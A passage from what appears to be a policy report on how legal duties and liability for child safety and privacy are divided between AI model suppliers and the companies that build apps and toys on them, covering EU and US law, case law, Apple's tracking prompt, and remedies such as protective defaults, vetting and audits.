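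Article 55 covers that class, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10 to the power of 25 calculations, a threshold the leading suppliers' main models almost certainly exceed. Suppliers of these models must test for large-scale risks and reduce them, secure the model against attack, and track and report serious incidents. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI or Google therefore has a legal reason to follow up reports of injuries in other companies' apps. The reporting duty begins only after harm occurs, so it doesn't cover a missing age check that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

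Article 25 covers companies that change roles. For example, a business that uses a general-purpose chatbot to mark school exams, which the Act classes as a high-risk use, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on that provider's duties. The company that first sold the chatbot must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing, unless it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a usage policy can therefore release the seller from a duty to help, whereas the CNIL gave Vectaury's contract clauses on consent no such effect.

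Another paragraph of Article 25 partly closes this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement also applies to suppliers of open-source general-purpose models.

An integrator that trains a model further may also become the provider of a new model, but Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects this to apply to very few companies.

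### Which duties apply now

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. The amendments postponed the high-risk rules and added a new prohibition. The dates in the table come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

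| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for integrators (Article 53) | Model supplier | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Risk reduction and incident reports (Article 55) | Suppliers of the most capable models | The same |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Provider of the finished system, usually the integrator | 2 August 2026 |
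| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50) | Provider of the system that generates it | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for certain systems already on the market |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent (Article 5) | Mainly the system's provider | 2 December 2026 |
| Changes of role and help for high-risk providers (Article 25) | Both | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as marking exams; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys |

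OpenAI has no general rule requiring a chatbot to identify itself as an AI, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires it. The app must tell people clearly, no later than their first interaction with it. The only general exception is when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Under the Act's preamble, providers should take account of users' ages, and a five-year-old may well believe that a toy bear can really talk, so a toy maker would be unwise to rely on that exception.

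The new prohibition comes closer than anything else in the Act to requiring a safe default. It also covers systems not designed to make sexual images. According to the preamble to the amendments (Council of the EU, 2026), providers of such systems must put "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place. A provider that left its customers to switch on all the safeguards would struggle to meet that standard. But the duty applies to AI *systems*, so a supplier that sells access only to a model could argue that the integrator is responsible.

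A talking bear may never count as high-risk. Toys are on the Act's list of regulated products, but the bear would qualify only if its AI affected safety and the toy needed an assessment by an outside body. Many toys don't need one.

The amendments also divide enforcement. The EU's AI Office supervises the models, and it supervises a finished system too if the same company, or another in its group, made both. It would supervise both ChatGPT and the model behind it. If an independent toy maker builds a toy bear on that model, the AI Office still supervises the model, but a national authority supervises the bear. Neither regulator would automatically see both the model supplier's records and the toy's instructions, so they will need to exchange evidence, as the two companies do.

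### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

People injured in the EU can claim compensation under separate rules on defective products, which date from 1985. Directive 2024/2853 replaces them for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Germany's new rules start that day and expressly cover apps, other software and AI systems, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

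Under the 1985 rules, lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own was a product. The new Directive states that it is, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server. A model behind an API should therefore count as software, and as a *component* if a manufacturer builds it into something else. The preamble says that information is not a product, so a supplier could still argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is only information. The defect probably lies in the software that produced the answer, but courts will have to decide.

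Under the Directive, a manufacturer is liable if its product was less safe than people were entitled to expect and caused damage, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

The kinds of damage are limited to:

- death and physical injury
- psychological harm, if it is medically recognised
- damage to property other than the product itself, unless the owner uses the property only for work
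- loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) uses the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their savings. The Directive doesn't cover humiliation or discrimination either, so a tenant rejected by a biased ranking system would have to claim under another law.

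### A child burned after talking to a toy

Suppose a company in Ireland starts selling a talking bear in January 2027 for children aged five and over. The bear runs on an American supplier's model through an API, with the adjustable filters off. A six-year-old in France asks the bear how to light a match, it explains, and the child burns her hand.

The family can sue the toy maker as the manufacturer of the bear. They can also sue the model supplier as the manufacturer of a component, but only if the model was defective and made the bear defective. If the toy maker were outside the EU, the importer would be liable too. If nobody knew who had made the toy, as with the My Baby Bunny that the BBC tested, the family could ask the shop to name a responsible company or its own supplier. The shop would become liable if it failed to do so within a month.

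The claim against the toy maker is strong. Courts judge a product's safety partly by the needs of the people it is meant for, and few parents would expect a toy for five-year-olds to teach children to light matches.

The claim against the supplier is much weaker. An adult with a camping stove might ask the same question, so a general-purpose model that answers it is not obviously defective. The Directive also gives component makers a defence if the defect was due to the design of the finished product. The supplier would say that the toy maker chose to sell to small children, left the filters off and wrote inadequate instructions. If the bear had started a sexual roleplay with the child, as FoloToy's Kumma did with testers, the family would have a better case against the supplier, because almost no product needs a model that introduces sexual subjects on its own.

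If the supplier were Google, it could also point to its ban on apps for under-18s to help show that the model was never meant for children. The ban would not block the claim, because a contract cannot exclude or limit liability to the injured person. The family would answer that courts consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use, and that sellers openly advertised toys as running on Gemini. If a supplier never enforces a rule, a court may find that breaches of it were foreseeable.

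The family would probably need records that only the companies hold. Once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose them. The court presumes that a product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. This should help when a model gives different answers to the same question and nobody can reproduce the conversation.

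Disclosure, however, covers only the evidence a company still has, and OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default. A parent who saves a recording or the chat history and writes to both companies immediately will be in a much better position than one who waits.

If both companies are liable, the family can claim everything from either of them. National law and the companies' contract then determine how they share the cost. Suppose the damages are €100,000, the family claims them from the supplier, and the supplier's terms require the toy maker to reimburse it. If the toy maker can pay, it bears the whole loss. If it is bankrupt and can pay only €20,000, the supplier loses €80,000. A supplier that lets thousands of small companies sign up with a credit card and a tick box takes on the risk that they can't reimburse it, without knowing how large that risk is.

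The Directive exempts free and open-source software, which can include open-weight models, if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A university's model would usually qualify, but one that a company gives away to promote its paid services may not. A toy maker that builds an exempt model into a toy is still liable for harm the toy causes, and may have nobody to share the cost with.

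### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

An American case has come closest to testing a model supplier's liability. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google as well as the app's owner, Character Technologies. The founders of Character Technologies had built language models at Google before leaving to start the company, and in 2024 Google hired them back and licensed their technology. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying model and supplied the computers that ran the service.

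On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution protects its characters' words as speech. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the words were speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed.

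Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. In American law, a component maker can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building a sound component into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google was closely involved in the app. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing.

At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling shows that such a claim can be made but not that it would succeed. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, and no jury decided whether Google was responsible.

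The ruling is less helpful to someone suing an ordinary API supplier. A company that only answers requests takes no part in designing its customers' apps, so the injured person would probably have to show that the model itself was defective. A supplier whose engineers help a large customer write its instructions would be closer to Google's alleged position. This gives suppliers an awkward incentive to help their customers less, since doing so could reduce their legal risk.

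Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why families also name the supplier in their lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. Anyone with a new claim against the company now has to compete with its other creditors.

### If the integrator left the filter off

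American courts have already considered who is responsible when a buyer declines optional safety equipment. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus had injured a driver in the depot. The bus company had chosen not to buy an alarm that sounds when a bus reverses. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer. It held that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety feature if:

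1. the buyer knows the product well and knows that the feature is available
2. the product is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses
3. the buyer is in a position to weigh the feature's benefits and risks for its own use

The test fits adjustable filters well, although it comes from one state and from a case that had nothing to do with software. Google would easily meet the second condition if its models are as safe without filters as it says. It would often meet the third, because the integrator knows who its users are. It might fail the first, because a developer who followed a quickstart and then read a page listing "built-in" filters for hate speech may have thought the filters were on. So the documentation errors that seemed minor earlier could matter a great deal in court.

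If an integrator knew about a free filter but left it off in a product for children, its lawyers would struggle to explain why. An auditor should therefore ask integrators to record why they chose each setting.

### Laws on chatbots in the United States

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. States have acted first, mostly by regulating the company that runs the chatbot.

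California's law on companion chatbots (SB 243), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to the "operator", the company that makes the chatbot available to users. The operator must tell people they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general enforces a similar state law on disclosure and suicidal users.

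Under both laws, a supplier that only provides the model is generally not the operator. The laws therefore leave disclosure and crisis procedures to the integrator, as the suppliers' contracts do, but a public authority or injured users can enforce the legal duties. California's duties towards minors also depend on what the operator knows, which gives a careless operator a reason not to ask how old its users are, a weakness that also appeared in COPPA.

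Another Californian law of the same date, AB 316, applies to suppliers as well. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or that somebody else shares the blame, so the law doesn't settle which company pays.

A 2024 Colorado law against discrimination in important decisions divided duties between developers and deployers. The legislature has since postponed the law and debated changes, so anyone relying on that division should check the current text.

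In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and restrict how developers use contracts to limit their liability. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, relies more on parents. It would let them set time limits and adjust privacy settings, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

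Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026 and warns that companies may face conflicting rules. She opposes age checks for every user and proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would set it once on the child's device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Integrators would then learn about a user's age from the phone's operating system without collecting identity documents. But the flag would miss children who use an adult's phone, and someone would have to build it into toys that have no such operating system.

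Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers, with published safety tests for minors. It argues that voluntary measures are too easy to withdraw. It also cites Common Sense Media, which in October 2026 rated even ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Ambrose's child flag would do little about that failure, since the developer of a product made for teenagers already knows roughly how old its users are. But she also wants policymakers to address conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts.

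JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes another threat to state laws, a federal policy that seeks a single, light national standard and authorises the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with it.

### The argument over strict liability

In 2026 a more radical proposal gained support on both sides of the Atlantic. Under strict liability in its strongest form, a company pays for any harm its activity causes, even if it was careful and its product had no defect. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner pays if the tiger hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took. The EU's new Directive is less strict, because the injured person must still prove a defect or have a court presume one.

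*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) presents a model bill on these lines, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in July. The bill's main argument is that victims can't prove a model was defective or its developer negligent if only the developer has access to the evidence. In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that have little ability to test or repair the model. The indemnity that OpenAI requires from its customers is one example.

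The bill covers only catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, so it would not help the family of the child with the burned hand. Few people expect a talking bear to cause a catastrophe, and most of the failures in this comparison are small ones that many apps could repeat.

European politicians have argued more broadly about whether AI needs new liability rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new rules when the European Parliament debated the subject in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that the manufacturer has to pay for it. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already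 provides a full set of rules.

Van Sparrentak's comparison with phone chargers supports less than she wanted, because charger makers are already liable for defective products and software makers will be too from 9 December. The strongest case for going further concerns harms the Directive doesn't cover, such as discrimination and lost money. Kokalari's reply also has a gap, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't compensate the people those companies harm.

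The companies disagree too. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the two companies supported opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

Kahn lists three drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The third would affect integrators most. If a supplier had to pay for every injury in its customers' toys, it might refuse to serve small toy makers, or sell its own toy and control the whole design. Children might be safer, but parents would have fewer companies to choose from. Open-weight suppliers could not refuse a customer, so some might stop publishing their models.

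Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, raises a different objection, that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse. Society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models, and he wants regulators or independent experts to check their work in advance. His objection is strongest against negligence rules, under which a company that investigates a danger creates evidence of what it knew. Under strict liability, a company would pay whether or not it had investigated, so it would gain less from ignorance.

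Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who sues AI companies, as saying that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law provides much of what is needed to hold them liable. But the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, at least in some circumstances, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law.

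### Whether model suppliers are more exposed than tracking companies

| | Tracking library | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim is about | The supplier's own collection of data | Harm in an app that another company built |
| What the injured person must show about the supplier | Collection without valid consent, and in some cases intention or knowledge | A defect or carelessness |
| Effect of the integrator's choices | Limited, because the supplier's code still sends the data | May explain the harm entirely |
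| Harm | Sometimes none beyond the collection | Usually an injury that the law recognises |
| Size of claims | Small sums for millions of people | Large sums for a few people |

The last row greatly affects the total. Meta could owe about $6 billion in the Flo case because each user can claim a fixed sum without showing any loss. Assuming a model supplier paid an average of $10 million for each death, it would have to lose 600 such cases to owe as much. Each family would also have to prove what happened in its own conversations, and lawyers can't easily combine such cases into one claim.

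Model suppliers are less exposed to the kind of case that tracking companies have lost. A bad default in a tracking library affects everyone who opens the app, and each of them may have a claim. But when a model's filters are off, most users see nothing harmful and have nothing to sue over. Model suppliers therefore have little legal reason to fix a default until somebody is seriously hurt.

The difficulty of proving causation also protects model suppliers. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of real harm from modified models, and suggest that one reason may be that it is hard to trace an injury to a particular modification. An injured person would have the same difficulty showing whether the harm came from the model's training, a missing filter or a poor instruction.

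Courts seem increasingly willing to recognise the harms involved. In 2026 a Los Angeles judge upheld a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Axios counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI in August 2026 over deaths, mental distress and other harm. But the OpenAI cases concern ChatGPT, and the Los Angeles case concerned Meta's and Google's own platforms, so none of the defendants can blame an independent integrator. A verdict against them would therefore be weak evidence of how courts would treat a supplier whose model runs inside another company's app.

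A model supplier that records what end users say can also face the same privacy claims as a tracking company. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google, whose AI transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the staff. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let their wiretapping claim continue because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it had done so. The ruling came before any trial, and other judges apply a stricter test. Under her approach, though, a supplier whose terms let it train on end users' words could face claims from every user of every app built on its model, and they would not have to prove that the model was defective. Suppliers that promise not to use customers' data, as OpenAI and Google do for most paying customers, have a much better defence.

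Knowledge can increase a model supplier's liability, as it did Meta's. Before PIRG published its tests of Kumma, a toy bear, OpenAI could say it hadn't known what the bear was telling children. If OpenAI had kept supplying its model to the unchanged toy afterwards, an injured child's lawyer could have argued that the harm was foreseeable and that OpenAI could have prevented it by closing one account. An auditor or parent who finds a dangerous reply should therefore report it to both the model supplier and the toy maker, and keep a dated copy of the report.

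## Choosing where to place each duty

The eighth check is to decide who should hold each duty. The holder must be able to carry out the duty, and someone else must be able to notice if the holder fails to do so. Six remedies can help: protective defaults, built-in safeguards, vetting, separate services for children, audits, and a check by a third party such as an app store.

### Protective defaults and built-in safeguards

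A protective default applies the safeguard until a developer switches it off, and a recorded opt-out keeps the developer's name, the date and the reason. A tracking library would send nothing until the app reported consent. A model API would block replies rated medium or high for harm, as Gemini's did until September 2024. The developer of an app for crime writers could still loosen the filter, but would have to record the reason.

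Few developers change privacy settings, even when privacy is in the news. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared iPhone apps from before and after Apple introduced a tracking prompt in 2021. Among apps with Facebook's library, the share that delayed starting it rose only from 1.0% to 2.2%. By the earlier estimate, reversing Facebook's default for the advertising ID would protect five or six times as many apps as are protected now. Rodriguez and colleagues also recommend cautious defaults, particularly to help developers with few resources.

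A default won't stop a developer who wants the data, and recorded reasons are worthless if everyone pastes in the same sentence. Leaving a model's filter on by default also blocks some legitimate answers. But a clinic's developer will soon notice the blocked answers and can change the setting in minutes, whereas a missing filter in a children's app may go unnoticed for months. Starting with the filter on is therefore better, unless the supplier publishes tests showing that the filter catches almost nothing the model writes.

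A built-in safeguard cannot be turned off, so it suits content that no legitimate product needs, such as child sexual abuse material. If it covered more than that, it would block the clinic permanently. Williams and colleagues warn that rules on model developers may stifle innovation if they make those developers too restrictive.

Tracking suppliers could build a consent request into each library, but the updated apps that Kollnig and colleagues tested contained 3.6 tracking libraries on average, so users might face several requests in a row. It would be better for the app to request consent and for each library to start tracking only after the user gives it.

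### Vetting and separate services for children

Vetting every customer would delay thousands of harmless projects, so it makes sense only in sensitive fields such as children's products and mental health. The work is manageable there. If 2% of the 18,000 organisations that used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023 made products for children, one person spending two hours on each review could vet all 360 in four or five months.

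A review still takes time, which matters more to a small company than to a large one. The supplier can reduce the delay by letting developers build freely and reviewing the product only before launch. A harder problem is that OpenAI and Google sell their own chatbots, so a start-up might have to show its plans to a future competitor. An independent assessor could do the review instead and tell the supplier only whether the product passed.

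A separate service for children would have strict filters that developers can't loosen, built-in child-safety instructions, and a promise from the supplier not to train on what children type. A developer who chose it would be telling the supplier that the app's users are children, which the supplier can't reliably work out from the text. But careless developers could stay on the ordinary service, and so could developers of general homework apps that children happen to use. A service strict enough for a five-year-old would also frustrate a teenager.

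App stores already have separate rules for advertising to children. Google Play requires apps that show adverts to children to use advertising libraries whose suppliers have certified that they follow its family rules. The suppliers certify themselves, so Google can enforce their promise, but the scheme doesn't give it test results to show that they comply. The scheme also doesn't cover analytics.

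Apple planned to ban other companies' adverts and analytics from children's apps, but relented after developers said this would harm their businesses, according to MacRumors' *Apple Softens App Store Guidelines Related to Third-Party Ads in Kids Apps* (2019). Apple's *App Review Guidelines* now permit both "in limited cases". The analytics must not collect anything that could identify a child or a device, and a person must review the adverts for age suitability.

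Google Play's family rules may have kept some trackers out of family apps. Only about 2% of the family apps that Rodriguez and colleagues examined contained Facebook's core library, compared with about 27% of their whole sample. However, children's apps have little use for Facebook login, which could explain much of the difference. Most of the family apps with the library still had advertising ID collection switched on, so the rules did not guarantee safe settings.

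### Audits

An audit tests the finished product and can compare it with the developer's records. It suits duties that only the integrator can carry out, such as age checks. But it is expensive, and its result goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. A buyer should therefore require a new test every year and after every model change.

Audits and monitoring can also intrude on end users, who never agreed to let an auditor or a model supplier read their conversations. Auditors can mostly avoid this by using test conversations, and suppliers can limit it by keeping only the messages their software flags.

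### What Apple's prompt stopped

The best evidence on third-party checks comes from App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which Apple introduced with iOS 14.5 in April 2021. An app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites must ask permission through an operating system prompt. If the person refuses, the phone gives the app a string of zeros instead of the advertising ID. Apple controls the ID, so this protection doesn't depend on the developer or the library.

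Kollnig and colleagues ran old and new versions of 1,685 apps for 30 seconds each, without touching them. They found that 26% of the old versions and none of the new ones sent the advertising ID. They had set the phone running the new versions to refuse all tracking, so the result shows only that a refusal works. Many developers also gave up asking for permission to track. About 51% of the new versions contained the code needed to read the ID, but only 25% declared that they might request that permission.

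Many users refused tracking when asked. Kraft and colleagues estimated that the share of American users advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%, according to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds*. Skiera, in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, notes that Apple enforced its rule from the first day, while regulators generally enforce privacy laws much later, if at all.

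Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, found that the number of apps soon recovered from an initial dip, so the predicted damage to the supply of apps turned out to be small. But *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* reports that online shops that relied on targeted adverts lost a lot of revenue, and that smaller firms bore most of the loss.

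### How tracking continued

Apple's App Tracking Transparency blocked one identifier but left tracking libraries in place. The average number of these libraries per app barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.6, and the number of tracking servers apps contacted before anyone touched the screen rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.7. Part of that increase probably came from Google reorganising its servers.

Kollnig and colleagues also found nine apps obtaining a shared identifier from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Umeng derived the identifier from details of the device. Apple's rules forbid this, but Umeng computed the identifier on its own server, where Apple couldn't block it. The researchers told Apple in November 2021. When they looked again the following February, some apps were still fetching the identifier and others had encrypted the traffic so that its contents were hidden. A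 small test on a newer version of iOS did not reproduce the problem.

Developers may have replaced the advertising ID with information that users type in. The economist Reinhold Kesler followed apps that were in Apple's store in both 2021 and 2025. The share declaring that they collected data linked to a user's identity rose from 10.4% to 24.1%, PPC Land reports. Some of this rise may only reflect better disclosure, because far more apps had privacy labels by 2025. Among apps that entered the store after ATT, the increase came mainly from contact details such as names and email addresses.

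### Why competition authorities objected

Apple wrote and enforced the App Tracking Transparency (ATT) rule, and it also sold advertising. It defines tracking as linking an app's data with data from other companies, so Apple's personalised adverts, based on data from its own services, need no ATT prompt. *Ad Personalization and Transparency in Mobile Ecosystems* (Breuer, Becker and Hollick, 2026) notes that Google's app store sells targeted adverts too, so both companies need data that their users may want to keep private.

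France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected to the method, as it explains in *Targeted advertising*. Apple's tracking prompt did not produce legally valid consent, so apps had to show their own request as well. Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice. France's data protection regulator said small changes would have fixed this without weakening the protection. Italy fined Apple another €98.6 million that December.

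Germany closed its case in August 2026 without a fine, after Apple agreed to redesign the prompt. PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that Apple must remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking". It must also let developers explain their advertising in up to 4,000 characters instead of a sentence or two. The changes are due around mid-December. Apple is bound to make them only in Germany, but Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that they will apply in almost all EU countries.

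The authority says it wants a free choice, not more consent. In *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, a commentary for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, Reuter (2026) argues that the decision weakens protection and clearly disadvantages users. That seems a danger, since 4,000 characters allows more than a page of persuasion when users are choosing. Even so, a company that protects users from its competitors should have to use equally neutral words when it asks for permission itself.

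### Whether anyone could do the same for models

No company has the kind of control over apps built on models that Apple has over ad tracking. An app doesn't need anything like the advertising ID to use a model, and its requests often go out from the developer's server, where the phone can't detect them. An app store can examine the app's screens and age rating but usually not its filter settings, while the model supplier can see the requests but not the screens. Websites and many toys don't go through an app store.

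Apple uses its power over apps to require them to disclose clearly when they share personal data with others, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. Apple revised this rule in November 2025, and Google added a matching one for Android in July 2026, according to *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, a guide by the software-testing company QAwerk.

Apple also rejects apps that break the rule. In *My App Review Rejection*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer quotes Apple's demand that the app explain what data it sends, identify the recipient and ask permission. Another developer complains in *iOS App Review* that Apple repeatedly rejected their app despite improvements.

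If apps comply with the rule, testers can more easily learn which company's model an app uses, though the app may name only an intermediary. But the rule covers where apps send users' words and doesn't regulate the model's replies, so an app can comply with every adjustable filter turned off.

An app store could ask developers about their filters, but it would have to check the answers. Of the updated apps that Kollnig and colleagues studied, 22% declared on their privacy labels that they collected no data. About 80% of those contained a tracking library, and 69% contacted a tracking server when first opened.

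A better check would combine the app store's age ratings with the model supplier's filters. The store could give each approved app a signed code stating its age rating, the developer's server would attach the code to every request, and the model supplier would apply the matching filters. Google, which sells its own models, would then be approving apps built on its competitors' models, so competition authorities would have reason to watch it as they watched Apple.

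### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Best suited to | Main cost or weakness | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective default with recorded opt-out | Waiting for consent, content filters | Blocks some legitimate uses until the developer changes it | Only if the company running the model adopts it |
| Built-in safeguard | Content no legitimate product needs | Allows no exceptions | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
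| Vetting | Children's products, mental health | Delays small firms and reveals their plans | Only through a hosting company |
| Separate children's service | Products made for children | Misses general apps that children use | Only through a hosting company |
| Audit | Age checks, disclosure, behaviour of the finished product | Expensive and soon out of date | Works, if the auditor can test the product |
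| App-store check | Disclosure, permission, age ratings | Can't see most filters or instructions | Works for apps in the store |

Regulators can't rely on suppliers alone, because the supplier of an open-weight model can't see how people use it. Audits and app store checks still work for these models because they start with the app.

Making suppliers responsible for everything could push them into their customers' markets, as critics of strict liability fear. Dividing the duties leaves more room for independent developers, as long as each duty is assigned to a named party.

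### A reading app for eight-year-olds

Suppose a four-person company in Dublin makes Pagepal, an app that helps eight-year-olds read, and sells it in Ireland and the United States. Children ask an owl character about the story, and a model API generates the owl's replies. Facebook's core library counts the pages where children give up. The app and the test results below are invented.

1. **Duties.** The company lists what could go wrong for a child and who could prevent it. It needs to know how many children stop on page nine, but not which ones, so it has no use for the advertising ID.
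2. **Terms and guides.** Google's terms rule out Gemini for this audience. The company chooses Anthropic's API, which allows products for minors, and looks up the extra guidelines itself in case the sign-up process doesn't show them. Apple's rules for its Kids category forbid sending identifying information to third parties, so the app must remove names from children's questions before the model receives them.
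3. **Bare test.** Facebook's library sends the advertising ID when the test app opens. Its automatic logging can also include names, email addresses and dates of birth, as Rodriguez and colleagues found. The model answers 200 questions about stories, and 24 replies are unsuitable. One sentence about the children's age reduces that to seven, and the supplier's child-safety instructions reduce it to three. All three describe a character's death in too much detail, so the company offers a menu of questions on those pages instead of free text.
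4. **Finished app.** Testers record the first 15 seconds and then hold 300 conversations, which take 25 hours at five minutes each. None goes wrong. When *n* independent tests find no failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which is 1% here. If children hold 50,000 conversations a month, as many as 500 could still go wrong, so the app needs a button for reporting bad replies.
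5. **Verification.** The company tells both suppliers in writing that the users are children and asks what each will do differently. If a supplier replies only with a link to its terms, the auditor records that it has shown no evidence of checking.
6. **Liability for data.** The letter gives Facebook "actual knowledge" under American children's privacy law. In Ireland, the two companies may be joint controllers for collecting the data. The company replaces Facebook's library with an analytics service that uses the data only on its instructions and receives no advertising ID, then repeats the bare test.
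7. **Liability for harm.** The company is the provider of the AI system under the EU's AI Act, and the manufacturer under the new product liability rules. It keeps a dated record of every setting and buys insurance.
8. **Placing the duties.** The company agrees the following division with its suppliers.

| Duty | Holder | What the other company must supply | Evidence | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
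| Send no analytics before a parent agrees | Analytics supplier | Developer passes on the parent's answer | Traffic recording from a fresh install | Data leave the phone before the answer |
| Ask the parent about analytics and the AI service | Developer | Both suppliers list the data they receive and how they use them | Screenshots and dated consent records | A child can tap "Agree" |
| Keep names and addresses from the model | Developer | Model supplier states how long it keeps requests and whether it trains on them | Sample of requests from the developer's server | A child's surname in the sample |
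| Tell the child that the owl is an AI | Developer | Model supplier trains the model not to deny it | First screen, and a question late in a long chat | The owl insists that it is a real bird |
| Prevent sexual replies to children | Model supplier | Developer declares that the users are children | Repeated tests, including long chats | One explicit reply |
| Make replies suitable for an eight-year-old | Developer | Model supplier provides filters, instructions and notice of model changes | The 200 questions, repeated after every change | More unsuitable replies after an update |
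| Respond to a child in distress | Developer | Model supplier flags the message immediately | Scripted conversations and a written procedure | The child sees an error code |
| Notice misuse across accounts | Model supplier | Developer sends scrambled user codes and a contact address | Log of alerts and what followed | Both companies learn of it from a newspaper |

The duty to make replies suitable for children is the hardest to place. Here the developer holds it, because instructions and a menu were enough in the tests. If many replies had still been unsuitable, the model supplier would have had to fix the model or tell the developer not to use it for children.

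A four-person company may not be able to negotiate this division with a large supplier, but it can still ask for each item in writing and choose another supplier if the first refuses. Regulators can help by requiring suppliers to provide the items in the third column to every customer.

### Checklist for an auditor

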